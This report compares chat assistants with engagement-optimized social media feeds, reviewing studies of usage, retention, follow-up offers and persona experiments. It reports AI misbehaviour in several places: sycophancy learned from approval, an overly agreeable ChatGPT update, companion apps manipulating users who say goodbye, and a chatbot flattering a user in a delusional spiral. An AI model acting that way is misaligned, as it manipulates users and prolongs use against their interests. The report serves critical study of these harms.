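# How chat assistants differ from engagement-optimized social media feeds, and whether the differences matter

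## What went wrong with feeds, and why assistants might differ

A chat assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, in which a language model writes answers to a user's typed or spoken requests. A social media feed is the stream of posts or videos that someone sees on opening Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. Many critics expect assistants to repeat the history of feeds, which came to hold attention at their users' expense. This report calls that expectation "the precedent". In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, draws on that experience to describe a pattern common to both products, in which people adopt the product quickly, parents and researchers worry, and the companies run their own safety tests and ask the public to trust the results.

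Defenders of assistants argue that they differ from feeds in four ways: people come to an assistant with tasks, long conversations cost the provider money, revenue comes from subscriptions rather than advertising, and a dissatisfied user can easily switch to a rival. Whether these differences matter depends on which feature of feeds caused the harm.

### How a feed chooses what to show

Early feeds listed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. According to Brady and Finkel's *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Facebook replaced that order with its first engagement-based algorithm in 2009, and Twitter and YouTube took similar paths. Engagement means measured use, such as minutes, clicks, messages or sessions, whether or not it benefits the person. An engagement-optimized feed ranks posts or videos by a model's prediction of what will keep the user viewing,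 clicking or reacting.

The process runs in a loop. When someone opens the app, the platform gathers candidate posts, and a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this person is to watch, like, comment on or share each one. The platform combines these estimates into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score. In an invented example, a like counts for one point and a comment for five. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.25. A post that insults the reader's political party, with a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of an angry comment, scores 0.55 and appears first. The platform places advertisements between the posts, records what the reader did, and retrains the model on that record, without measuring at any step whether the reader was glad to have seen the insult.

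*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking by predicted views, clicks and watch time as central to the large platforms. This kind of ranking changes which posts people see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 the average post in X's algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from friends have also become a small part of what people see. In City Journal's *How Social Media Became Antisocial*, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel says people spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends or accounts they follow. Most of the rest is spent on videos from strangers that they didn't ask to see.

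### The chain behind the precedent

The case against feeds has four links, and each can hold or fail separately.

Advertisers pay for space beside content that people are looking at, so a feed company earns more when people scroll for longer. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on recommender systems, formalizes this incentive by defining an "engagement learner" as a platform whose payoff is the total engagement of all users with all items.

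The company therefore measures use. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) lists the usual measures: time on platform, clicks, shares, comments, return visits and session length. These are easy to count, but they leave out the user's long-term cognitive health, the vulnerability of adolescents, and the people who never open the app but are affected by the misinformation it spreads.

The system then learns to produce what the company measures. This doesn't require ill will. Brady and Finkel, professors at Northwestern University, argue that the platforms set out to maximize engagement and produced polarization as a by-product. Part of the problem is that fast, impulsive reactions dominate the click data, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out. A model trained on that data therefore learns what provokes people more than what they would endorse on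 reflection. Users learn too. Research by Brady and others on 7,331 Twitter users, quoted in Noahpinion's *Save us, Digital Cronkite!*, found that people whose outrage earned likes and shares became more likely to post outrage again.

Finally, users end up worse off than they would be with the feed they would pick on reflection. An audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, also cited in Noahpinion's essay, comes closest to testing this directly. It found that, compared with reverse-chronological order, the engagement ranking amplified hostile political content that users said made them feel worse about the other side.

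Experiments support the learning link better than the harm link. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 82% of those switched to the algorithmic feed reported using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also became slightly more conservative in their opinions on policy and current news, by 0.12 standard deviations. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not shift their opinions the other way, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow activist accounts, which they kept following after the switch.

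So a feed's ranking can raise use and change people in ways they did not request. But Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, party allegiance or hostility between the parties. They studied active users of one platform under one owner, and they compared two kinds of feed but did not test having no feed. Stray and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of 9,386 adults on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Their less divisive rankings reduced partisan hostility by only 0.03 standard deviations, and they too found no effect on well-being. Time on X rose slightly, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. Engagement and harm therefore seem less closely linked than the chain implies. Neither experiment has much bearing on teenagers. *Having struggled with addiction, I’m staying away from AI chatbots* (Szalavitz, 2026) mentions a recent multi-million-dollar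 judgment against Facebook and YouTube over their alleged injuries.

### A chat assistant in the same terms

An assistant's model also learns from human reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the British magazine Prospect describes it, the company pays thousands of people to compare possible answers and choose their favourites, then trains the model to give similar answers. It keeps tuning the model with feedback from the live product, much as a feed uses likes and shares.

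*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a session as a series of interactions 1 to *T* and defines the system's payoff as the sum *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*<sub>T</sub>, where *y*<sub>t</sub> is what the system gains from interaction *t*. For a video feed, *y* is engagement. The same framework covers a language model if *y* is human approval. Approval differs from time spent, since people may well prefer the shorter of two answers. It also differs from benefit, since training on approval can strengthen assistants' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant.

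An assistant answers on request, whereas a feed has content ready before the user asks for anything. Each answer also costs money to produce. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) contrasts generative AI, where inference (the computation that produces an answer) takes substantial computing power and energy, with the web services of the 2000s, where each additional use cost so little that advertising could pay for everything.

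Providers of assistants also track retention, the share of users who come back or renew a subscription after a stated period. If 1,000 people try an assistant in March and 400 of them use it in April, one-month retention is 40%. Companies disagree about what retention means. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* lists frequency of return and time spent among the measures that advertising would push a company to maximize and that may not match how much an assistant helps people. Both readings are plausible, because people return to products out of habit as well as because they are useful, and retention counts both kinds of return.

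### The four differences at full strength

Tasks give an assistant's provider something better to measure than time spent, because users can tell when a task is done. Someone who wants to understand a lab report can tell when he has understood it, while someone scrolling a feed has no comparable end point. OpenAI says that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Its agent is the extreme case, since it can book an appointment or summarize an inbox while the user is elsewhere.

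One objection to the idea that more use brings in more revenue is the cost of inference. An extra minute of scrolling costs a platform almost nothing and may show another advertisement, but an assistant's provider has to pay for the computing power behind each extra answer and earns nothing more if the user has already paid for the month.

The subscription argument also concerns the link between use and revenue. A flat-rate subscription brings in the same amount whether a customer uses the assistant for ten minutes or ten hours a month, and the customer renews only if the month seemed worth the price. Anthropic, which earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, has ruled out advertising in Claude on these grounds. It argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for time spent and frequent visits, when the most useful exchange may be a short one.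 Anthropic and OpenAI are describing their own products, though, and their stated aims are weaker evidence than measured results would be.

Easy switching is an argument against the harm link. Someone who leaves Facebook leaves friends behind. Asoni and colleagues observe that assistants mostly serve one person at a time, so a user who switches gives up no such network, and the firms they surveyed already use several competing services at once (multi-homing). If an assistant wastes its users' time, they can leave before the damage has lasted long. But they have to notice the damage first, and flattery makes that harder. Asoni and colleagues surveyed businesses, not consumers, and they caution that assistants may yet acquire the features that concentrated the older markets. They also disclose ties to the industry, including advisory work for Microsoft and, for Farronato, a seat on an Anthropic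 advisory council.

None of the four directly affects the learning link. A model that learns from approval will learn what wins approval, regardless of what the provider charges or how easily users can leave.

### No motive, no means, no harm

People who reject the precedent of feeds often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that the provider has no motive to prolong use, that it has no way to do so, and that prolonged use would do no harm.

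Cost and subscriptions affect only a company's motives, and the best-known rejoinder also concerns motives. Brady and Finkel, writing in June 2026, answer the objection that chatbots are conversational tools and not social networks by saying that "the issue is not the technology. It is the business model." They argue that when a product is free and advertisers pay, the money comes from capturing attention, as it did in television and social media. OpenAI introduced advertisements into ChatGPT early in 2026 and said that they do not influence the answers. Brady and Finkel think this assurance is beside the point because they expect a company that depends on engagement to shift its design decisions towards whatever brings people back, even if advertisers have no influence on the answers.

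Brady and Finkel's argument about motive is persuasive, within limits. It does not apply to a product without advertising, though its maker still needs subscribers to renew. It also overlooks the cost of serving users. A broadcaster pays nothing extra when a viewer stays for another hour, while an ad-funded assistant profits from another answer only if the advertising brings in more than the answer costs. And their evidence of sycophancy comes from assistants that advertising could not yet have shaped, so the technology cannot be as irrelevant as they claim in their slogan.

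The claim that providers lack the means is the weakest of the three. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* predicted in 2025 that chatbots would become more engaging than feeds because they adapt to each user and speak in realistic voices. Brady and Finkel add that chatbots address people in the first person and that people trust them more than they ever trusted feeds. These are forecasts, not measurements, but OpenAI has already had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. That shows training can produce a model that pleases people in ways that make it less helpful, even when the provider does not want one, so a provider's lack of motive does not rule it out. Outsiders would also struggle to detect the problem because, as Belli notes, only the user and the company see a conversation, whereas researchers can collect what a feed shows from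 public profiles.

People who disagree about whether assistants are harmful are partly talking about different harms. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, argues that social media is populist and polarizing and that AI may be the opposite because it spreads the views of experts. Brady and Finkel reply that the most encouraging experiments used chatbots that researchers had built to challenge people's beliefs, and that a company seeking engagement would have little reason to build such chatbots. Szalavitz, who writes about addiction, worries that chatbots may capture people's attachment, where feeds capture their attention. Chatbots offer company that never tires or loses patience, and she fears that some people will let it replace human company. She knows of no brain-imaging studies that test the idea. Her description would fit a lonely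 person who spends three hours seeking reassurance from an assistant much better than a programmer who spends three hours with one on a stubborn bug, though both add the same amount to the provider's engagement figures.

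## Find out what users come for

According to the argument from tasks, people open an assistant to get something done, so the provider gains by finishing the job. Someone who needs a spreadsheet formula leaves once it works. They will probably return with their next problem if the assistant supplied the formula quickly, but they may try a rival if it took all evening.

Finishing tasks quickly doesn't necessarily reduce an assistant's total use. If one assistant settles a question in three messages and another takes nine, a satisfied user of the quick one might bring it ten questions a week and send 30 messages, while a user of the slow one might give up after two questions and 18 messages. Total minutes or messages don't show what people use a product for or how much use each task takes, so anyone judging a real product needs to find out both.

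### What people ask ChatGPT for

Detailed public figures exist for ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample covered logged-in users of the Free, Plus and Pro plans, but excluded people who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and deleted conversations.

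Software removed personal details from the messages, and a language model then classified each one by following written instructions, without any researcher reading them. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages as context. A message such as "10 more" is impossible to classify on its own, but it is clearly a request for more ideas when it follows a request for outings to take with teenagers. The researchers tested the instructions on public conversations that people had also labelled, and report that the model's labels correlate highly with the human ones.

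One set of instructions sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, such as what to look for in a health plan. "Doing" means requesting output, such as a rewritten email or computer code. "Expressing" covers messages that seek neither, such as a remark or a feeling. Over the whole period, asking made up about 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%.

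In a separate set of messages sorted by topic, practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, health and fitness, creative ideas), writing and seeking information together accounted for about 77%. Tutoring and teaching alone made up 10.2%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%. A 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, but it drew on examples collected by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. People are probably more likely to post about getting comfort from a chatbot than about using one to fix a paragraph, so a sample of actual messages is the better guide to ordinary use.

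OpenAI now publishes a monthly series called OpenAI Signals, which applies the same instructions to a million messages a month from adults. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans up to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* give these shares for the first and latest months:

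| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together fell from 76.9% of messages to 69.7%. Images and other media grew, but asking for a picture is also a task. Technical help shrank by two-thirds, perhaps because programmers moved to specialized tools. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that technical work is moving to its coding agent, Codex, which Signals leaves out. If so, some of the most clearly task-like use has moved from the chat app to another OpenAI product.

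"Everything else" has more than doubled. It contains self-expression (small talk, personal reflection and role play), questions about ChatGPT itself, and messages the classifier could not categorize. Talk for its own sake may therefore have grown a lot since 2024, but by this classifier's count it makes up at most about 17% of messages.

The monthly series is not directly comparable with the 2025 paper. Search Engine Journal points out that, for mid-2025, seeking information accounts for 24% of use in the paper but 18.3% in Signals. OpenAI has not explained the gap. Each Signals release also revises earlier months. The difference between the paper's 27% for work use in June 2025 and the 32.2% for September 2026, for example, does not show that work use had recovered.

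### Non-work use is not idle browsing

Chatterji and colleagues found that the non-work share of ChatGPT messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. In Signals, it rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Over the year Chatterji and colleagues studied, daily work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million, but non-work messages grew eightfold. The shift happened among long-standing users as well as new ones.

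The classifier checked only whether a message seemed likely to be part of someone's job, so non-work messages are not necessarily a sign that the tool is turning into a pastime. Homework, recipes and letters to a landlord all count as non-work, as does the classifier's own example, a question about whether ice reduces pimples. Users aged 18 to 25 sent around 46% of the messages from people who had given their age, and only about 23% of messages from users under 26 concerned work. Many of these users are presumably students.

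By the paper's figures, at least about four in five non-work messages in late June 2025 were requests for information or output. Expressing made up 13.8% of all messages. Even if all of those were non-work messages, non-work requests made up at least 59% of all messages.

But a request does not guarantee an end point. A user can see when a letter is finished, but it is harder to tell when someone worried about a mole has asked enough, and a remark about a bad day has nothing to complete. In July 2024, asking and doing each made up roughly 46% of messages. By late June 2025, doing had fallen to 34.6% and asking had risen to 51.6%, so the requests with the clearest end point made up a smaller share. Those shares don't show that the newer questions go on longer than they need to, but questions fit the argument from tasks less well than letters do.

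Chatterji and colleagues also roughly measured satisfaction, using a model to look for signs of pleasure or annoyance in the user's next message. By July 2025, exchanges rated good were more than four times as common as those rated bad. The ratio was highest for self-expression, at more than seven to one, compared with 2.7 to one for technical help. Providers that train on approval should be wary of this result, because users show the most pleasure in conversations with the least to finish. The measure also misses the success that the argument predicts, because a person who gets an answer and closes the app sends no next message.

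### Whether the tasks get finished

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that people had made public through share links on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The mix of uses varied by product. Seeking information accounted for 63.3% of messages on Perplexity, which is built around web search, and 34.2% on ChatGPT. Claude had the largest share of technical help, at 17.0%.

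The researchers then had a language model list what the user wanted in each conversation and judge whether the assistant had dealt with each aim completely, partly or not at all. Claude dealt completely with 88% of aims, ChatGPT with 83%, Gemini with 77% and Perplexity with 67%.

These scores make it plausible that assistants complete most of what people ask for, at least in conversations people think worth sharing, but they are a poor basis for ranking the products. People probably share the conversations that went well, and only 946 came from Claude. When three of the researchers checked a sample of 133 aims, the model's verdicts matched theirs about 87% of the time, so its error rate is larger than the gap between Claude and ChatGPT. Perplexity's score may be low partly because some users search for answers as steps towards something else.

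The scores also don't show that people left once they had what they wanted. The median conversation with ChatGPT or Claude contained two aims, and we can't tell from the scores whether the user thought of the second or the assistant suggested it.

### Time per user

By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Someone who scrolls past a post every five seconds gets through 26 posts in just over two minutes. An answer usually takes longer to read than a post, so comparing minutes seems fairer than comparing messages with posts.

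The app-analytics firm Apptopia estimates that the average daily user spent 25.2 minutes in ChatGPT on 2 March 2026 and 20.6 minutes on 11 May, a fall of 18.3%, according to Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress*. A comparison with Instagram or TikTok would need Apptopia's figures for the same weeks, and even then the minutes would measure different things. Time in a feed is nearly all viewing, while time in an assistant includes waiting for an answer and copying it somewhere else, and leaves out whatever an agent does while the app is closed. A feed company that lost 18% of its viewing time in ten weeks would have less advertising space to sell, but the same fall for an assistant could mean that answers had improved or that users had lost interest.

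OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February, but Digiday warns that the data do not suggest a direct link between the ads and the fall in time per user. Time per user stayed broadly stable in the first weeks after the ads arrived. Many users may have seen few ads or none, because the test had limited advertising space and delivered fewer ads than planned. Apptopia's figures also include no comparison group of similar people who saw no ads. They average over everyone who opened the app on a given day, so an influx of light users lowers the figure even if nobody's habits change. Newcomers are a less convincing explanation for the 14.5% fall in time among the heaviest tenth of users, but the approach of the summer holidays or a faster model could also have affected those users.

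OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at first and have tried twice as many kinds of task. Like retention, this growth could reflect either usefulness or habit. The number of kinds of task is a cumulative count, so it can only rise. OpenAI's data start with accounts opened in mid-October 2025 and run to the end of May 2026, so the six-month figures can only include accounts opened by about the end of November.

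### Long conversations and large numbers

Counting conversations understates how much use happens in long ones. Suppose that 5 of every 100 conversations run to 40 turns and the other 95 run to 4. The long ones contain 200 turns and the short ones 380, so 5% of the conversations account for 34% of the turns. A provider could truthfully report that 95% of its conversations are brief without revealing how much of its use comes from the long ones.

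Real conversations are skewed in the same direction. In Yan and colleagues' data, the median conversation had 2 turns, the mean was 4.62, and some had hundreds. A long conversation may still involve little continuous use. ChatGPT users took 26 minutes on average to send their next message, which suggests that some had left and come back.

The 1.9% figure for relationships and personal reflection could understate how much of people's chatting is about those topics. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each sampled conversation, so a 40-turn conversation probably counted for no more than a 4-turn one. They weighted the results by each day's total volume of messages, which would not correct for conversation length. In a hypothetical case where relationship conversations ran to 40 turns and all others to 4, 1.9% of conversations would contain 16% of turns. The paper does not report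 length by topic.

Even taken at face value, the 1.9% share amounts to about 48 million messages a day, based on ChatGPT's volume of roughly 2.5 billion a day in mid-2025. If each person who raised such matters sent ten messages, that would be nearly five million people a day. The small share makes it reasonable to say that ChatGPT isn't mainly a companion, but the number of people is a better guide to whether enough of them confide in it for the effects to matter.

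The share also depends on what counts as a personal conversation. A New York Times report on internal OpenAI documents, which The Geek's *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь. В OpenAI заметили тревожную тенденцию* summarizes in Russian, put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Almost half of those concerned relationships and dealings with other people, which is about 7% of all conversations and more than three times the paper's figure. The two figures could both be right, because people can bring a task and a personal trouble at once, and a topic label records only one of them. A request for help answering a partner's angry text is about a relationship, for example, but the paper's classifier could file it under writing or how-to advice.

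### Who supplies the figures

Most of this evidence comes from the company it describes. *How People Use ChatGPT* has seven authors, six of whom list OpenAI as an affiliation. They released their classifier's labels for 100,000 messages from public conversations, so outsiders can check how it sorts them, but they did not disclose the instructions behind the satisfaction measure. Signals provides only totals, not message text, and OpenAI (2026) says it adds random noise to the statistics to protect privacy. Outsiders therefore cannot reclassify the messages behind those totals under their own definitions, for example to count how many requests for advice are really requests for reassurance.

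The figures leave out business accounts and Codex, which makes ChatGPT's users look less focused on tasks than they are. They also leave out deleted conversations and people who opted out of training, which may make users look more focused on tasks than they are, because people have most reason to protect their intimate conversations. Users who say they are under 18 are excluded too, although teenagers are central to the worry about feeds. The figures also don't cover companion apps, which people open for company.

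OpenAI's headlines need checking against its own numbers. *From asking to doing* (2026) announces that AI is moving from something people ask to something they put to work. Its evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, which compares two settings and doesn't show a change over time. Most consumer messages now come from outside work, where asking is still the largest category. In the year that Chatterji and colleagues studied, use shifted from doing towards asking.

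## Check whether the assistant prolongs the conversation

Someone who opens an assistant with a task may stay after it is done. A person might ask how long cooked rice keeps, get the answer in one message, accept an offer of recipes for leftovers, and still be reading about fermentation twenty minutes later. They may be glad of those twenty minutes or regret them, and the provider's usage figures would look the same in both cases. This is the main reply to the argument from tasks, and it means anyone judging a product needs to know what happens after the first request.

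### How a longer session can leave someone worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a feed user as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self has the person's actual goals and is worse off for the lost time. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have hoped the host would take it away.

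In the model, each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self while that self is still interested, and the time spent on it could have gone to something else worth *W*. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*. Each item also appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, and when it does, the person moves on to the next item whatever the reflective self wants.

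A session therefore has two stages. While the person still wants to be there, they see 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gain *v* − *W* from each. Once they have had enough, impulse keeps them for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs them *W* and gives them nothing. The expected length of the session, *T*, and the expected benefit, *S*, are:

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

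*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, the reflective self sees this coming and doesn't open the platform at all. The following invented cases set *W* at 1 and *v* at 3:

| Case | *q* | *p* | Items seen (*T*) | Benefit (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Stopping is harder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
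| Stopping is much harder | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second case from the third. Sessions grow from two items to three in both, but the user's benefit rises by half in one and falls by a quarter in the other. If the platform keeps making it harder to stop, sessions grow until they reach six items, and then people quit the platform altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

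The platform in this model wants to make people happy and takes long sessions as a sign that it has succeeded. A provider without advertising could make the same mistake by treating longer conversations as a sign of satisfaction.

Sessions can also grow longer without any weakness of will. Kleinberg and colleagues describe someone looking for a video on how to pair AirPods with a phone. One good video might be worth 5 and end the search, for a net benefit of 4. If the videos were poor, each worth 1.5 and leaving the person still searching three times out of four, the person would watch four on average, for a net benefit of 2. An assistant that gives half an answer and offers the other half would have the same effect, so this example is most relevant to people who come with tasks.

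The model is theoretical, and the paper gives no estimates of *p*, *q* or *v* for any real product. The model also treats items as independent of one another, which suits a feed better than a conversation, where the fifth answer may make the first four worth reading. In another of the paper's examples, more tempting content is also more enjoyable, and people benefit from it up to a point.

### Which self answers a follow-up offer

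Unlike someone scrolling a feed, a person who wants to continue with an assistant normally has to think of a request and type it, which gives the reflective self a chance to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to a similar case, a page that makes the user choose the next video. Having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, but the previews can tempt it again, especially if there are many of them. If each preview independently has a 20% chance of tempting the user, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three will.

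When an assistant ends an answer with "Would you like me to turn this into a weekly plan?", it shows the user a possible next request, and the user only has to agree. Suggestions that users can tap take even less effort. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026) includes the instructions for a shopping assistant that generates three such suggestions, worded from the user's perspective. Under these instructions, if the user's intention is clear but broad, the suggestions should be questions that narrow it. If it is already clear and specific, they should broaden the scope with "complementary, alternative, or exploratory questions", so a shopper who knows exactly what they want is invited to look at something else.

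When an assistant prepares a daily briefing unprompted, the user doesn't make the opening request either. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit a platform, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that posts embedded on other sites bypass that decision. A notification about a briefing could do the same. But someone who turned the feature on may have made a considered choice, and a five-item briefing ends, unlike a feed. It matters more whether the assistant invites the user to continue after the fifth item, and whether people who turn the feature off miss it.

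Small obstacles do affect whether people continue a conversation. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots. When the first answers took about 2.7 times as long to arrive, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by around two percentage points. We can't tell from this which self was deciding, since the reflective self would also lose time by waiting, and these visitors knew they were testing models.

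The large studies of ChatGPT use classify what users send, so they don't show how often answers end with an offer or whether users value the offers. The coding scheme in *CoWriter* (2026), a project on writing with a language model, marks each question, choice, request for action or proposed next step in a conversation and records whether the other side followed it up. Applying it to a sample of ordinary conversations would show how often assistants make offers and how often users accept them. The acceptance rate would not settle whether users value the offers, though, because people can also accept on impulse.

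### What a warmer manner changed

The best experimental evidence on how an assistant's manner affects use comes from *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of Agnes AI, a general-purpose assistant based in Singapore. The researchers randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to one of two personas for 18 days in December 2025. Both personas ran on the same model with the same capabilities. The relational persona had to acknowledge the user's feelings before answering, say "we", and ask how the user felt about the conversation's progress. The other had to give the answer first and not use 50 words when 10 would do. One of the researchers works for the company behind Agnes.

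Users with the relational persona exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages, opened 8.1% more sessions and spent 10.6% more time. They also created 12.3% more files (images, videos, slide decks and reports).

The researchers then sorted people by their opening message, which they had sent before seeing either persona. In the first session, the relational persona had these effects:

| Purpose of opening message | Users | Rounds | Time | Files |
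|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a task | 3,960 | +0.7% (not significant) | +6.5% (not significant) | +2.5% (not significant) |
| Explore knowledge | 1,884 | +15.9% | +17.2% | +18.7% |
| Socialize | 3,248 | +16.0% | +10.8% | +2.8% (not significant) |

These results give the argument from tasks some support. People who wanted an image edited or a video made stayed for about as many rounds with either persona, while people who came to chat stayed longer with the warmer one but created only slightly more files. But more than half of the users in the table did not start with an image or video task. Many of the knowledge seekers also wanted something specific, such as homework help or a translation, and they too stayed longer with the warmer persona.

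The differences between the groups are less certain than the table suggests. Li and colleagues analysed the counts with Poisson regression, whose usual margins of error assume that a count's variance is about equal to its average. But knowledge seekers created an average of 0.47 files each, with a variance of about 1.6, and the published margins do not appear to allow for this extra spread. A rough correction nearly doubles the margin on their 18.7% rise in files, which is then no longer statistically significant. With the same correction, the difference in rounds between task users and the other two groups could also be due to chance. The overall increase in rounds is more certain because the researchers also found it with a second method.

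Arriving with a task also didn't determine how people used the assistant later. After the first session, the relational persona led to 12.2% more sessions that opened with a task and 49.4% more that opened with socializing. These figures group sessions, not people, so someone who came for a slide deck on Monday and to chat on Thursday counts in both. The effect on the number of sessions seemed to grow from 3.4% in the first six days to 30.4% in the last six, though the evidence for that growth is weak. The effect on time shrank from 9.3% to 2.6%.

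Li and colleagues did not ask whether users were satisfied or regretted the time they spent, and they caution that files don't show that users achieved what they wanted. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, warmth might have made each answer worth more, kept people interested for longer, or made it harder to stop. The experiment also had no neutral version, so some of the gap may exist because the terse persona shortened conversations.

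### When a company counts rounds as success

Conversation seems unlikely to become an end in itself in an online shop. In *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy*, Jarboui and Memari (2025) describe a shopping assistant that their employer, Gorgias, runs for thousands of brands. They classified the first messages of a million interactions from the first half of 2025. Almost 70% were about a product's details, use or availability, and they concluded that shoppers nearly always arrive with a clear product in mind.

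They then built a new rule for deciding when the assistant should recommend something and when it should ask a question first. The system searches the shop's catalogue and compares the products' relevance scores. If a few products score far above the rest, it recommends one of them. If many score about equally, it asks the shopper to be more specific. The word "nails" is vague in a shop that sells hundreds of nail products but precise in a beauty shop that sells only a few. Asking made sense because the right product was among the first ten results about 60% of the time for the most precise searches, but only about 20% of the time for the vaguest.

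Jarboui and Memari tested the rule on real customers and measured success by the average number of rounds in a session. Conversations grew longer, which they describe as more engaging. The share that led to a purchase rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Asking a question instead of making a recommendation adds a round by design, so the measure would have risen even if no shopper had been better served. Sales wouldn't be a reliable measure either, since a shopper who learns that a jacket runs small and decides against it has had good service. The test needed a measure of whether people found what they wanted, such as how often they later returned what they had bought. Although Gorgias's assistant isn't general-purpose, it shows how a company can come to measure success by conversation length even when its users arrive with tasks.

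### Goodbyes and spirals

It's usually hard to tell when a user's reflective self has had enough, but a goodbye makes it clear. *Emotional manipulation by AI companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that companion apps gave a manipulative reply to over 37% of announced goodbyes. An offer to continue after a recipe might serve the user's purpose, but pressuring someone who has just said they are leaving is much harder to defend. The figure only covers apps that people open for company, and a general-purpose assistant might do much better. Anyone with an account can check by saying goodbye to an assistant twenty times, in different kinds of conversation, and reading the replies.

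The most extreme long conversations on record come from people who developed delusions while talking to a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. In one quoted exchange, a user suggests that an AI's inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience. The chatbot asks whether they should explore the idea more deeply and calls it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Without the flattery, the offer would look ordinary. The researchers tracked 28 features of the messages but did not include proposals to continue, so the study doesn't show how common such offers were.

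It does link other features to longer conversations. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may have been more likely to turn to romance. Some of the message labels are also wrong, since a language model assigned most of them and its labels matched those of human readers only moderately well.

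Moore and colleagues looked for people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, recruiting them through a survey, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support organization. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the organization had documented almost 300 such cases. Moore and colleagues also left out logs without signs of delusion. Their sample can show what happens in bad cases but not how common those cases are, and it includes no long conversations that ended well for comparison.

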